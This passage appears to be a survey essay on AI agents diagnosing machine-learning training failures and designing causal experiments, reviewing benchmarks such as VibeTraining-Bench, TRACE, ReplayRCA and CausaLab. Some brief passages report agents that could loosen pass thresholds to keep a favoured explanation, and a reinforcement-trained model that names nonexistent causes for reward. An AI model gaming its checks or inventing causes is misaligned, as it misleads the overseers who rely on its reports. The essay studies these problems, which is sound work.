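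In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had trained normally on examples a few hundred tokens long (tokens are the word-pieces a model reads). On a dataset with examples of up to 4,914 tokens, an eight-machine run ran out of memory in its first backward pass, the stage that computes the gradients. According to the logs, every processor holding the last group of layers had requested a single block of hundreds of gigabytes, more than twice its free memory. The name of the operation responsible did not appear in the logs.

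The long examples were one suspect. The way the run split the model's layers between processors was another, and so was communication between the eight machines. The agent ran a small check with long examples on one machine, and the error came back in about three minutes, including under other ways of splitting the work. That left the length of the examples. A request so large suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of its input, and the agent found one in the code. When the model's attention mechanism looked up stored values for each token, its backward pass allocated gradients for the entire table of values instead of only those it had used. For b examples of L tokens each, this takes

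(b × L) × (b × n) × 512

values of two bytes each, where n is the number of stored entries per example.

A small run on a CPU confirmed the oversized allocation. After rounding to the memory system's block size, the formula also reproduced all 16 logged requests exactly. The researchers inferred the length L separately for each request, which makes an exact match easier to get. But on the single machine, every inferred length matched the length of an example in the batch, which would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. The decisive check took about half an hour on one machine.

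This is much faster than the usual way of working. Wen and colleagues cite a study of another company's platform, where training failures escalated to specialists took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose. In another study of failures on a shared platform, developers who could not reproduce a fault locally kept changing the job and resubmitting it until it worked.

Amazon's agent traced all 61 problems to a cause and confirmed a fix or workaround for each, and 50 of the diagnoses reached the code itself. These results show that the procedure works, but they don't measure how often a language model would succeed alone. Most of the checks narrow the search before the agent starts, because a failed check points to the component it covers. A human reviewer also approves the agent's plan, decides on critical changes, such as a rerun outside the plan or a fix that would alter what a check tests, and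 chooses what to do next when the agent has no hypothesis left that a single job could test. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records before the reviewer confirms it. The paper doesn't report how many first hypotheses were wrong or how often the reviewer overruled the agent, which would be the most useful figures for judging the agent's own reliability.

Plumbline's agent chooses which tests to run but can't change the rules for passing them during an investigation, so it can't keep an explanation it favours by loosening a threshold. This restriction would be worth copying even if agents became much better at diagnosis. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for experiments that fail because of the training environment, or the software that runs the agent's experiments, rather than the model. Its agent diagnoses these failures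 from error logs and proposes a repair, which then goes through ordinary code review and integration tests.

### When the run is not the one the agent intended

An agent that launches its own runs can also cause the fault it later has to diagnose. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. The benchmark gives an agent a 9-billion-parameter base model, training data, training code and 16 or 24 hours on eight processors. It must improve the model on one of five kinds of task, such as operating a computer terminal or repairing software. In some tasks, the agent may also edit the harness, the code that connects the trained model to its tools. After each attempt, it can request a validation score and records of what the model did. At the end, it submits one system for a hidden test.

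On the terminal task, GPT-5.6 Sol's first trained model solved 7 of 50 validation tasks. The agent then tried to continue training from that checkpoint, but it gave the loader the path of a subfolder instead of the main checkpoint folder, so training started from random weights. It made this mistake in its second, fourth and sixth decisions. The sixth used a new data mixture and a lower learning rate, and the resulting model solved 0 of 50 tasks. For the seventh, the agent corrected the path, checked that the intended weights had loaded and kept everything else the same. The resulting model solved 12 of 50.

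This last comparison is about as good a causal test as a single pair of runs can be, because only the starting weights differed. If the sixth model's true solve rate had been 24%, like the seventh's, its chance of solving none of 50 tasks would have been roughly one in a million.

The agent corrected the fault only after it had affected three decisions. The case study doesn't report what the agent concluded in the meantime, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol misdiagnosed the earlier failures or left them unexplained. The stated purpose of the sixth decision was to preserve learned behaviour while covering more tasks, and its lower learning rate fits that aim. The agent may have believed that further training was making the model forget, but lowering the learning rate is also an ordinary precaution that it could have taken without that belief.

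A quicker test was probably available from the start. A model that guesses evenly among 150,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln(150,000), or about 11.9. A model with random weights starts near the corresponding value for its own vocabulary size, while a trained model's loss is normally far lower. The first loss value in the log of the second decision should therefore have revealed the fault without a validation score. The score was a poor guide because bad data, a badly chosen learning rate or a broken harness could also have produced a zero.

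With the bug fixed, the final system scored 8.9% on the hidden test, the same as the untrained starting system. In validation, it solved 12 tasks and the first model solved 7, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. So the agent had good evidence that the wrong path caused the zero, but weak evidence that its new data and learning rate had improved anything.

Other agents in the benchmark had to interpret even smaller differences. GLM-5.2 added instructions to the harness without changing the model's weights, and the model solved 52 of 150 software repairs both before and after the change. It solved 37 repairs both times, 15 only before the change and 15 only after it. If the instructions had no effect, those 30 tasks changed outcome by chance, and the difference between two such totals has a standard error of about √30, or 5.5 tasks. Kimi K3 kept a change that raised its score from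 60 to 63, and Qwen 3.8 Max rejected one that lowered its score from 59 to 56. Both choices were reasonable for an agent that must submit something, but with this much noise, neither result supports a conclusion about what the change does.

GPT-6 Astra had better evidence for one of its changes. It saw in the records of its trained model's software repair attempts that the model was using the wrong Python installation. The agent corrected this in the harness without retraining, and the number of solved tasks rose from 45 to 55. If reruns vary as much as GLM-5.2's seem to, a gain of ten tasks is slightly less than two standard errors, so the score alone would only suggest that the fix helped. But the agent had seen the mismatch before making the change, and should have expected correcting it to raise the score. After further changes to the training, the agent submitted a system that raised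 the test score from 32.9% to 53.7%.

GPT-6 Astra's work on the terminal task shows that a real fault may not explain a poor result. The agent repaired several errors in how the harness read the model's output. Turns with such errors fell from 35 to 23, but solved tasks also fell, from 13 to 9. The drop in solved tasks may well be noise, but there was no sign that the output errors had held the model back, and the agent went back to the earlier harness.

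Over the five tasks, the six agents raised the average test score from 22.7% to between 31.0% and 38.3%, compared with 47.3% for the version of the model that its developers had tuned. These scores measure improvement, which is only loosely related to diagnosis. An agent can improve a system while being wrong about why it improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified its bug without improving the test score. The ranking is also uncertain because Peng and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, and Kimi K3, which had the highest average, was only 1.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

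### Tests that score the explanation itself

Few benchmarks grade a model's explanation of a training result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) on 20 November. METR is best known for measuring how long tasks take people and whether models can complete them, and the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In evaluation design, models have gone from clearly below METR's standard to slightly above it within a year, with the release of newer models such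 as Claude Opus 5.5.

Neither task involves explaining a training result, so both are indirect evidence at best. Diagnosis partly resembles both the checkable tasks, where models are strongest, and the tasks that need judgement. A rerun with one thing changed can check an explanation, and in the memory example it took little compute. For a regression that appears only late in a very large run, the rerun may take nearly as much compute as the original, and someone has to decide whether the explanation is good enough to justify it.

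OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the test closest to this task. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes it as 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that the company's teams had encountered, including unexpected drops in performance, anomalous training metrics and subtle bugs. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs. The model gets a container with the code and records of past runs, and must identify and explain the root cause of each problem. Its score is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt.

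These problems are realistic, and the answers come from people who eventually solved them. An engineer on the original team could have changed one thing and run the training again, but OpenAI mentions only that the model has access to code and records, not that it can launch new training runs. The test therefore appears to cover forming and weighing hypotheses from existing evidence, but not confirming them with another run.

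The published results are now mostly of historical interest. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model at replicating research papers. With only 20 problems, each is worth five percentage points, and a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 11 points, so a modest improvement could easily have been missed. It may also be that writing research code and diagnosing a bad result are separate skills that don't improve together.

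OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) found no plausible chance that the model would reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the earlier card equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. That judgement covers much more than diagnosis and predates the GPT-6 models.

A high score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A would not show that a model can recognize when a disappointing result is only seed noise. Every problem in it is a real bottleneck with a known cause, so a model that always finds something to blame is not penalized. On an ordinary project, many disappointing results are only noise, and the correct diagnosis is that nothing in the recipe needs fixing.

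## Noticing that something changed without identifying what

Experimenters can test whether a model invents causes by secretly altering a system, or leaving it alone, and asking the model what happened. They already know the true answer, so nobody has to agree on one afterwards. Researchers have done this with formal languages, simulated machines and advertising data, and have used reruns to test similar questions about failed agents. None of these is a language model's training run, so the results are indirect evidence about training changes.

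### Seeing a difference and naming the rule

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced Elenchos, a test that uses formal systems such as the lambda calculus. The lambda calculus is a tiny language of functions and their arguments, with a few rules for simplifying expressions. The model gets a reference system and a second version whose rules may differ. It has to decide whether they do and, if so, work out which rule changes explain the second version's behaviour.

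The models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to identify which rules were different. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More reasoning helped only modestly, a result that Steiglechner and colleagues call preliminary.

An invented example shows why identifying a change is harder than detecting one. Simplifying the expression (λx. x x) y normally means replacing each x in "x x" with y, which gives y y. Suppose the altered system returns y x. This result proves that something changed, but at least two alterations would explain it. The system may replace only the first x, or it may never replace an x in the argument position. Simplifying (λx. z x) y separates them, because the first alteration gives z y and the second gives z x. Identifying the change therefore requires a test where the possible explanations lead to different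 results.

Detection scores can also overstate a model's ability to notice changes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which examines whether models notice edits to their own output, warns that models tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions about detection. Including unaltered systems in the test exposes this bias.

### Which part of a machine changed

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) uses three simulated mechanical systems: a bouncing ball, a mass moving between two walls on a rail, and a block on a slope pushed by a periodic force. In each simulation, either nothing changes or one parameter jumps to a new value at an unknown time. For the ball, the agent receives ten seconds of noisy measurements of its height, velocity and impacts, then chooses whether bounciness, mass, air drag, gravity or nothing changed. The score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing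 would average 19% over the three systems.

Some changes can't be identified from the measurements. Making the ball bouncier after its last bounce has no effect. Once the ball lies still, the contact signal depends only on mass times gravity, so doubling either one gives the same reading. Bendinelli and colleagues removed such cases as far as they could, and kept a change only if its effect on at least one measurement was more than twice the noise. An agent should therefore nearly always have enough evidence to find the answer. Nobody filters real training runs like this, and a team probably can't tell some training changes apart using the records it keeps.

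With low noise, GPT-5.5 was right 93% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 85%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and MiniMax M2.7 29%. With four times as much noise, the first three fell to 83%, 59% and 56%, while MiniMax M2.7 stayed near 30%. Each model ran in different agent software, and newer models have since replaced all four, so their ranking matters less than what helped them.

Knowing how the system worked helped most. In the main test, agents had a description of the physics, the names of the measurements and three labelled examples of each possible answer. Removing the description and all the names, including those of the possible answers, lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83% to 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56% to 31% at high noise. Removing only the examples did not detectably lower accuracy. The agents seem to have reasoned mostly from the physics, which suggests that a model diagnosing a training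 run will need the code and configuration as well as the curves.

Knowing what would have happened without the change also helps a great deal. A conventional classifier that learned from the same three examples per answer was right 28% of the time at high noise. Its accuracy doubled to 56% when the researchers subtracted the path the same system would have followed without the change. Only a simulator can supply that path exactly. The nearest equivalent in training is a baseline run, which is much less exact because of seed noise.

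Some of the agents' success was specific to the cases they could inspect. In another version of the test, they had to write a program that would diagnose any simulation of the system. At high noise, GPT-5.5's programs correctly diagnosed 73% of the simulations it could inspect, but only 55% of new ones.

### Finding a cause when nothing changed

An overall accuracy score combines three kinds of error: missing a change, naming the wrong cause and reporting a change that didn't happen. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) report the cases where nothing changed separately. They built a simulator of digital advertising campaigns, in which an agent has to explain why a campaign's results changed. Advertising is far from model training, but the agent faces a similar problem, with noisy metrics, several plausible causes and evidence spread over many records.

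Each case covers two periods of equal length. In the second period, the simulator applies one of eleven causes, such as an exhausted budget or stronger competition, or applies none. The agent searches a database with Python and SQL and names a cause. For some causes it must also name the affected segment, for example mobile users in the United States. An answer counts as a full attribution only if both parts are right. In cases with no applied cause, noise and seasonal patterns still move the metrics, and the correct answer is that there is no signal.

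| Model | Full attribution, all 235 cases | Correct on the 20 no-change cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training on the task | 15.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after imitating correct solutions | 63.7% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after further reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 85% |

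The small Qwen model first learned to imitate 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8. Reinforcement learning on simulated cases then gave it the best overall score in the test, but its accuracy on cases with no change fell from 76% to 49%. In the other 51% of attempts at those cases, it named a nonexistent cause.

With only 20 no-change cases, the size of this fall is uncertain. The model attempted each case five times, giving 76 correct answers out of 100 before the fall and 49 after. The drop would be about 4.1 standard errors if all those attempts were independent, but only 1.8 if the five attempts at a case always agreed. There is stronger evidence that accuracy falls, because all four reinforcement-learning runs that Sun and colleagues report made the model worse on no-change cases. One run added a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model, which should have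 protected its 76% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 30%. The size of the effect may therefore vary a lot between training runs.

It is not obvious from the reward why this happened. For each answer, the model earned

r = 0.65 × A + 0.30 × F + 0.05 × format

where F is 1 for a full attribution and 0 otherwise, and A gives partial credit when the cause is right but the segment is not. The last term rewards an answer in the required format. A correct "no signal" earns the full reward of 1, exactly like a correct cause, and a wrong answer of either kind earns 0.05. The reward therefore never pays for an invented cause. What it does pay for is the answer most likely to be right, and when most cases have a real cause, that answer will often be a cause even if the evidence for it is weak.

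Suppose no-change cases are as rare in training as in the test, where they make up 20 of 235, and a model sees evidence that is five times as likely if nothing changed as if something did. By Bayes' rule, the odds that nothing changed are (20/215) × 5, or about 0.47. That is a probability of 32%, so a real cause is still more likely, at 68%. If the model can identify real causes of this kind more than 47% of the time, it will score higher on average by naming one than by answering "no signal".

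That threshold suggests why a model that gets better at identifying real causes could also invent more false ones. As it improves, naming a cause has the higher expected reward in more of the doubtful cases. Partial credit has the same effect, because a named cause can be half right and still get some reward, while "no signal" can't. Inventing causes would do more harm where real causes are less common. In a project where half of all differences are only noise, the same evidence would make "nothing changed" 83% likely. This explanation follows from the reward, but Sun and colleagues did not test it, for example by training with more no-change cases.

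Claude Opus 5 did well both at attributing changes and at not inventing causes, so a model can do both. But a model that does well on one causal task may still invent causes in another. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on only 30% of no-change cases here, although it correctly predicted the effect of freezing the embeddings in every pair when it had the descriptions.

A trainer could also penalize a wrong cause more than a wrong "no signal". Another remedy is to test whether something changed before asking a language model why. In *LLM-Assisted Diagnostics for Simulation–Reality Discrepancies in Manufacturing Systems*, Bhat, Akcay and Martagan propose a method that first separates systematic deviations from random noise statistically, then uses a language model to attribute the cause. A training team could do the same by first comparing a difference with seed noise. This would catch many invented causes,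 though not those where something real but irrelevant, like a seasonal pattern, had moved the metric.

Even when there was a real cause, the trained model often confused it with a similar one. It failed to recognise a drop in ad quality in 46 attempts, and in 24 of these it blamed stronger competition. In the simulator, both raise the cost per click and make people click less often, but a drop in ad quality also makes the ads appear less often. The data needed to tell the two apart was in the database.

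### Which step made an agent fail

When an agent fails after dozens of steps, its developers want to know which step to fix. The Who&When benchmark (2025) has 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents, some of them 130 steps long. A model reads each record and names the agent responsible and the decisive step, and the score is how often its answers match the labels. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the best accuracy on the decisive step as about 14%, a figure from the benchmark's first results.

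Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this in *Abduct, Act, Predict* with a prompt that follows Pearl's account of counterfactuals. The model first infers a hidden reason for a suspicious action, such as a mistaken assumption. It then states what the agent should have done instead, and predicts the three to five turns that would have followed to judge whether the task would have succeeded. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the 58 runs by a hand-built team.

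The new prompt also numbered the steps in the record. Without the numbers, accuracy on the first set fell to 17.8%, almost exactly the same as with the plain prompt. Leaving out the first or last reasoning stage but keeping the numbers lowered accuracy by only six or seven points. Models may have done poorly on the original task partly because they miscounted the steps. Weng and colleagues do not report results for the plain prompt with numbered steps, which would settle this. They nevertheless present the causal reasoning as the main advance, and write that numbering "alone" contributes 29.7 points, although they never tested it alone. An AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work on this paper, including the analysis, so these explanations of the results are largely a language model's own.

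The prompt also has the model only predict the consequences of its correction, not test them. Shah proposes rerunning the agent instead. His method goes back to a step, samples a new decision from the same model, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns.

One complication is that deciding a step again also changes everything after it. In an invented run of three steps, only the second matters, and it goes wrong half the time. Redoing the second step lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 50%. Redoing the first has the same effect, because the agent then reaches the second step afresh. Redoing the third changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step that still has a clear effect, which here is correctly the second. For failures that need two mistakes together, he divides the blame by averaging each step's contribution over different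 combinations of the others. Both procedures gave the right answers in small artificial cases with known causes, a necessary check that doesn't show whether they work on real agents.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use reruns to score the model that makes the diagnosis. Small language models worked as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds and adjusting stock. The researchers collected 62 runs that failed consistently, with 66 steps on average. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run and learns that it failed, but not why. It chooses one step t and one replacement action a′. The simulator returns to the moment before t and carries out a′, and the original agent continues alone. The score, called causal repair, is

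ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where aₜ is the agent's original action, and Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Both sums run over k = 5 continuations. The second term is a placebo, which shows how often the agent would have succeeded after a restart with no correction at all.

One failed run, in which the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, ended with a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The diagnosers proposed different repairs:

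| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund a larger amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

For the first repair, the score is 100% − 20%, or 80 points. The last row shows why the placebo matters. Restarted from step 42 with its original refund, the agent succeeded three times out of five, probably because it got another chance to write the email. When the refund was changed, those runs failed. Across the whole test, runs restarted at a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, such recoveries would have counted toward the diagnosers' scores.

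The average scores of thirteen recent models ranged from +32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored +42.9. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4. So current models can often find a useful correction in a long record, but much less reliably than they solve many other technical problems. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

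These scores are more informative than agreement with labels, because a model can sometimes match the labels by using a shortcut. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. In their own test, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from +45.2 to +28.1.

Five models also supervised runs as they happened, without being told which would fail. The supervisor saw each irreversible action in advance and could replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in on all 62 failing runs and only 3 of the 25 successful ones, but its corrections raised the success rate by just 30.6 points, about 15 fewer than when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. Most of these corrections made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. GPT-6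 Luna also stepped in on every failing run, but it did so on 8 of the 25 successful ones too.

### Whether the responsible step is the step to repair

A step can be responsible for a failure without being the best place to repair it. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy may fix the run, and so may correcting the refund, so either step counts as a correct answer under causal repair. But preventing the next failure requires knowing about step 5. They therefore say that explaining why agents fail would require labels as well as reruns.

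The results suggest that whether a diagnosis is correct and whether it repairs the run are overlapping but different questions. When a diagnoser chose the step that other models chose most often, the average repair was +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 for other steps. But GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with this consensus most often, ranked only eighth for repair. Consensus among models is only weak evidence of the true cause, so this comparison can't show how often a repair succeeds without identifying that cause. A correct diagnosis can also fail to repair a run, because some runs contain several independent mistakes and the test allows only one correction. Five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model.

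Training runs have the same problem. Lowering the learning rate might stabilise a run that a batch of corrupted data had destabilised. A rerun that changed only the learning rate would confirm that the fix works, but not that the original rate was too high. Testing that would require keeping the original rate, removing the corrupted data and seeing whether the run was still unstable.

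## Designing experiments that separate rival causes

Removing the corrupted data while keeping the original learning rate helps distinguish between the two explanations for the instability. The new run should be stable if the data was the cause, but remain unstable if the learning rate was too high.

### What observation leaves open

In an invented example, a team notices that gradient spikes (G), unusually large activations (A), which are the signals inside the network, and loss spikes (L) tend to occur together during training, often in the same step. Gradient spikes may enlarge the activations, which then raise the loss (a chain, G → A → L). Large activations may instead cause both kinds of spike (a fork, G ← A → L). Or the chain may run the other way (L → A → G).

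Collecting more logs will not settle which of the three structures is correct. Suppose the relationships are linear, G and A have a correlation of 0.8, and A and L have a correlation of 0.5. Then all three structures give G and L a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In all three, G and L are also uncorrelated among steps with equally large activations. Such structures are called observationally equivalent, or Markov equivalent. The logs do rule out G → A ← L, because G and L would then be uncorrelated across all steps.

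Interventions can separate the remaining three:

| Structure | Cap the gradients | Cap the activations |
|---|---|---|
| G → A → L | Loss spikes stop | Only loss spikes stop |
| G ← A → L | Loss spikes continue | Both kinds of spike stop |
| L → A → G | Loss spikes continue | Only gradient spikes stop |

Capping the gradients might leave two structures standing, while capping the activations always leaves one. The usual measure of this difference is expected information gain:

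gain = H(before) − Σ P(r) × H(after r)

H is the uncertainty about the structure, in bits, and the sum runs over the possible results r. With three equally likely structures, H is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Capping the activations removes all of this uncertainty. Capping the gradients leaves one bit two thirds of the time, so it removes 0.92 bits on average.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) combined this idea with a language model. The hypotheses were in ordinary language, and a statistical procedure chose the experiment that best distinguished between them. This system did better than people on the study's tasks, while language models alone did worse.

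### A claimed limit on language models

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that such failures are unavoidable under the usual training methods. Their theorem covers any model that scores an answer y to a question x as a weighted sum of fixed features:

s(x, y) = ⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩, with ‖w‖ ≤ B

Here φ turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, w contains the learned weights, and B limits their overall size. Let κ be the largest possible size of φ. If the right answer y⁺ and the wrong answer y⁻ have features with a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then

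s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

The difference in scores can't exceed the size of w times the distance between the two lists of features, and that distance is at most κ√(2δ). If Bκ is 1, reducing δ from 0.02 to 0.0002 lowers the largest possible difference from 0.2 to 0.02. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, because descriptions of similar causal structures share nearly all of their text. A model would then need larger weights to tell them apart as the number of variables grows.

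The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions probably don't describe current models. The theorem assumes fixed features, which require "lazy" training, in which the parameters barely move from their starting values. Much of what neural networks learn comes from changing their features. The theorem also assumes that the right and wrong outputs are nearly identical, which is doubtful for a model that reasons at length, since two lines of reasoning can differ in hundreds of words. Finally, the argument hardly depends on causality, so it would also apply to any yes-or-no question about a long document, where the two possible outputs share almost all of their text. Yet language models answer many such questions correctly.

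The paper's illustration also wrongly treats a chain and a fork with identical correlations as distinguishable in principle. The two are Markov equivalent, so nobody could use those correlations to tell which is which.

Roy and Parbhoo's proposed solution is to ask a language model small questions, such as whether one variable would change if somebody set another, and have an ordinary program use the answers to update the probability of each possible causal structure by Bayes' rule. This method raised GLM-5.1's score on Corr2Cause, the test about lettered variables described earlier, from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100, which suggests that breaking the problem into parts helps a great deal. But nobody actually intervenes on the variables. The model has only the listed correlations, so where these leave the structure open, its answer can only be a guess. The proof that the method finds the right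 structure assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time.

They also report a growing advantage over trained models on graphs of up to 24 variables. The correct answer to all 18,000 questions in that test is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score perfectly.

The theorem doesn't prevent a language model from choosing a real experiment and learning from its result. Several benchmarks test this in simulated systems.

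### Two objects and a machine

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a simulated machine and four objects, two of which affected it. Either of the two could switch the machine on under one rule, while the other rule required both. Players chose which objects to place on the machine, saw whether it switched on, and chose when to stop and answer. With 16 possible sets of relevant objects and two rules, there were 32 possible answers. Each test had two outcomes and could at best halve the remaining answers, so even an ideal player would need about five tests.

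The "either" rule was easy for people and for the stronger models. When the machine needed both objects to switch on, 34 of 51 adults gave a fully correct answer, compared with 22 of 24 attempts by GPT-5 and 15 of 24 by GPT-5 mini. None of the other four models succeeded more than 10 times. The "both" rule is harder because testing objects one at a time never switches the machine on. Testing training changes one at a time can likewise miss a change that helps only in combination with another.

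Samiei and colleagues conclude that models often explore less efficiently than people, which holds for some models, but there is little sign of it for GPT-5. In the attempts they got right, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 13.8 tests on average and GPT-5 needed 10.4, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. GPT-5 looks inefficient only beside six "top" adults, who needed 8.5 and whom the researchers had selected for their perfect accuracy. GPT-5's 24 attempts covered only six different arrangements, so its lead over the average adult is less certain than the totals suggest.

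### Controlled experiments on a budget

The machine responded to every test without noise, and tests were free. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, added noise and a limited budget. The agent sees an outcome Y and a list of variables with meaningless names, and must work out which of them affect Y directly. It can buy observations or, at a higher price, experiments in which it sets chosen variables to different values in two groups. The direct effect of a variable Xⱼ is

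θⱼ = E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x + 1, others = z)] − E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x, others = z)]

where the other variables stay at the same values z in both groups. In an invented case, each unit of X₁ adds 2 to X₂, and each unit of X₂ adds 3 to Y. Raising X₁ by one raises Y by 6, although X₁ affects Y only through X₂. If the agent holds X₂ fixed, the difference disappears. Batch size, the amount of data behind each update, raises the same problem in training. Doubling it while using the same total data halves the number of updates, so a worse result may come from having fewer updates.

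Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of the errors in 3,802 attempts by thirteen models to the design of experiments, and very few to the interpretation of results. Their scoring makes a high figure likely because it assigns each error to the earliest step that failed, and an agent that never tested a variable had no evidence to misread. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which the researchers supplied the experiments. When these held the other variables fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 when it had the same amount of data from experiments without that control. The model could usually interpret well-controlled experiments, but it often failed to account for missing controls.

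The budget was large enough for a good strategy. A fixed statistical procedure, which screened the variables and then ran one controlled comparison for each, succeeded in 299 of 300 trials. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of helping agents do better:

| Help | Exact answers | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | Rose from 17% to 78% | None except at the largest budget, and there in 15% of attempts |
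| Basic statistical tools | About as many, at a fraction of that budget | Still rare |
| A limit on the size of each purchase | Rose from 21% to 64% | Rose from 22% to 73% of attempts |
| A written five-step procedure, for three models | 87%, 73% and 40% | Rose from none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt |

Extra money mainly let the agent test more variables, still without controlling the others. The purchase limit helped partly because it settled how many samples the agent would buy. The best limit was 7 samples, and a reliable comparison needed 6.58. The instructions changed all three models' behavior but not always their accuracy. GPT-6 Astra and two other models ran controlled experiments without any instructions. GPT-6 Astra got every case right, but the other two got only 60% and 53% right, so controlled experiments alone weren't enough.

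The sample sizes come from a standard formula that also applies to training runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ when the noise has standard deviation σ, each group needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

If seed noise is 0.004, as in the earlier worked example, detecting a difference of 0.010 in loss takes three runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 0.002 takes 64. An agent that understands controlled experiments perfectly may still lack the compute to run the one it needs.

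### Good predictions from a wrong structure

*Can an LLM agent discover a causal law* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausaLab, a simulated laboratory of imaginary crystals. A hidden law connects properties such as radiation, temperature and frequency. The agent reads past measurements and changes properties of one crystal, writing down its current causal graph at each step. It then predicts the frequency of a different crystal.

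From observations alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time in systems with six variables. Its causal graphs were much less accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.47 out of 1. F1 combines the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links found. So an agent can forecast results well and still be poor at predicting what would happen if it changed something.

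Agents also stopped early, leaving about half of their interventions unused whether they succeeded or failed. In failed attempts, the final theory matched the agent's own data only 45.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% in successful ones. Having agents check their theory against the evidence they had collected raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. This check needs no new experiments, so an agent in a training project could test, with very little extra effort, whether its explanation fits every run so far.

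In CausaLab, giving the agent an expert's sequence of interventions raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 90% but made its causal graphs slightly worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that the act of choosing experiments helps an agent find the structure. Some evidence from people supports this. In the harder condition of Samiei and colleagues' study, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for others who watched the same tests. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very well with supplied experiments in Causal Discovery Bench. The expert's sequence may simply have contained what the agent needed to predict the frequency, but little about the other links.

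*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a stricter test in which a model without tools receives results from interventions and must write formulas that reproduce the whole system. In the version that hides the order of the variables, GPT-5.4 identified causal links with an F1 of 0.89, but it found every variable's exact causes in only 28% of problems. Its formulas fully reproduced both the given results and those of new interventions in 29% of problems. Two conventional search programs did so in 54% and 62%, so an agent that can write and run such a program should probably do so.

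### When the evidence is biased

In all of these tests, the agent could see every variable that mattered. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, hides some of these variables. The agent designs drones by choosing how much armour to put on each component. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits one design for a mission of 1,000 drones. It wins if at least 75% survive, or 55% in the hardest of the 14 scenarios. The researchers calculate that the best designs achieve survival rates of about 78% to 85%.

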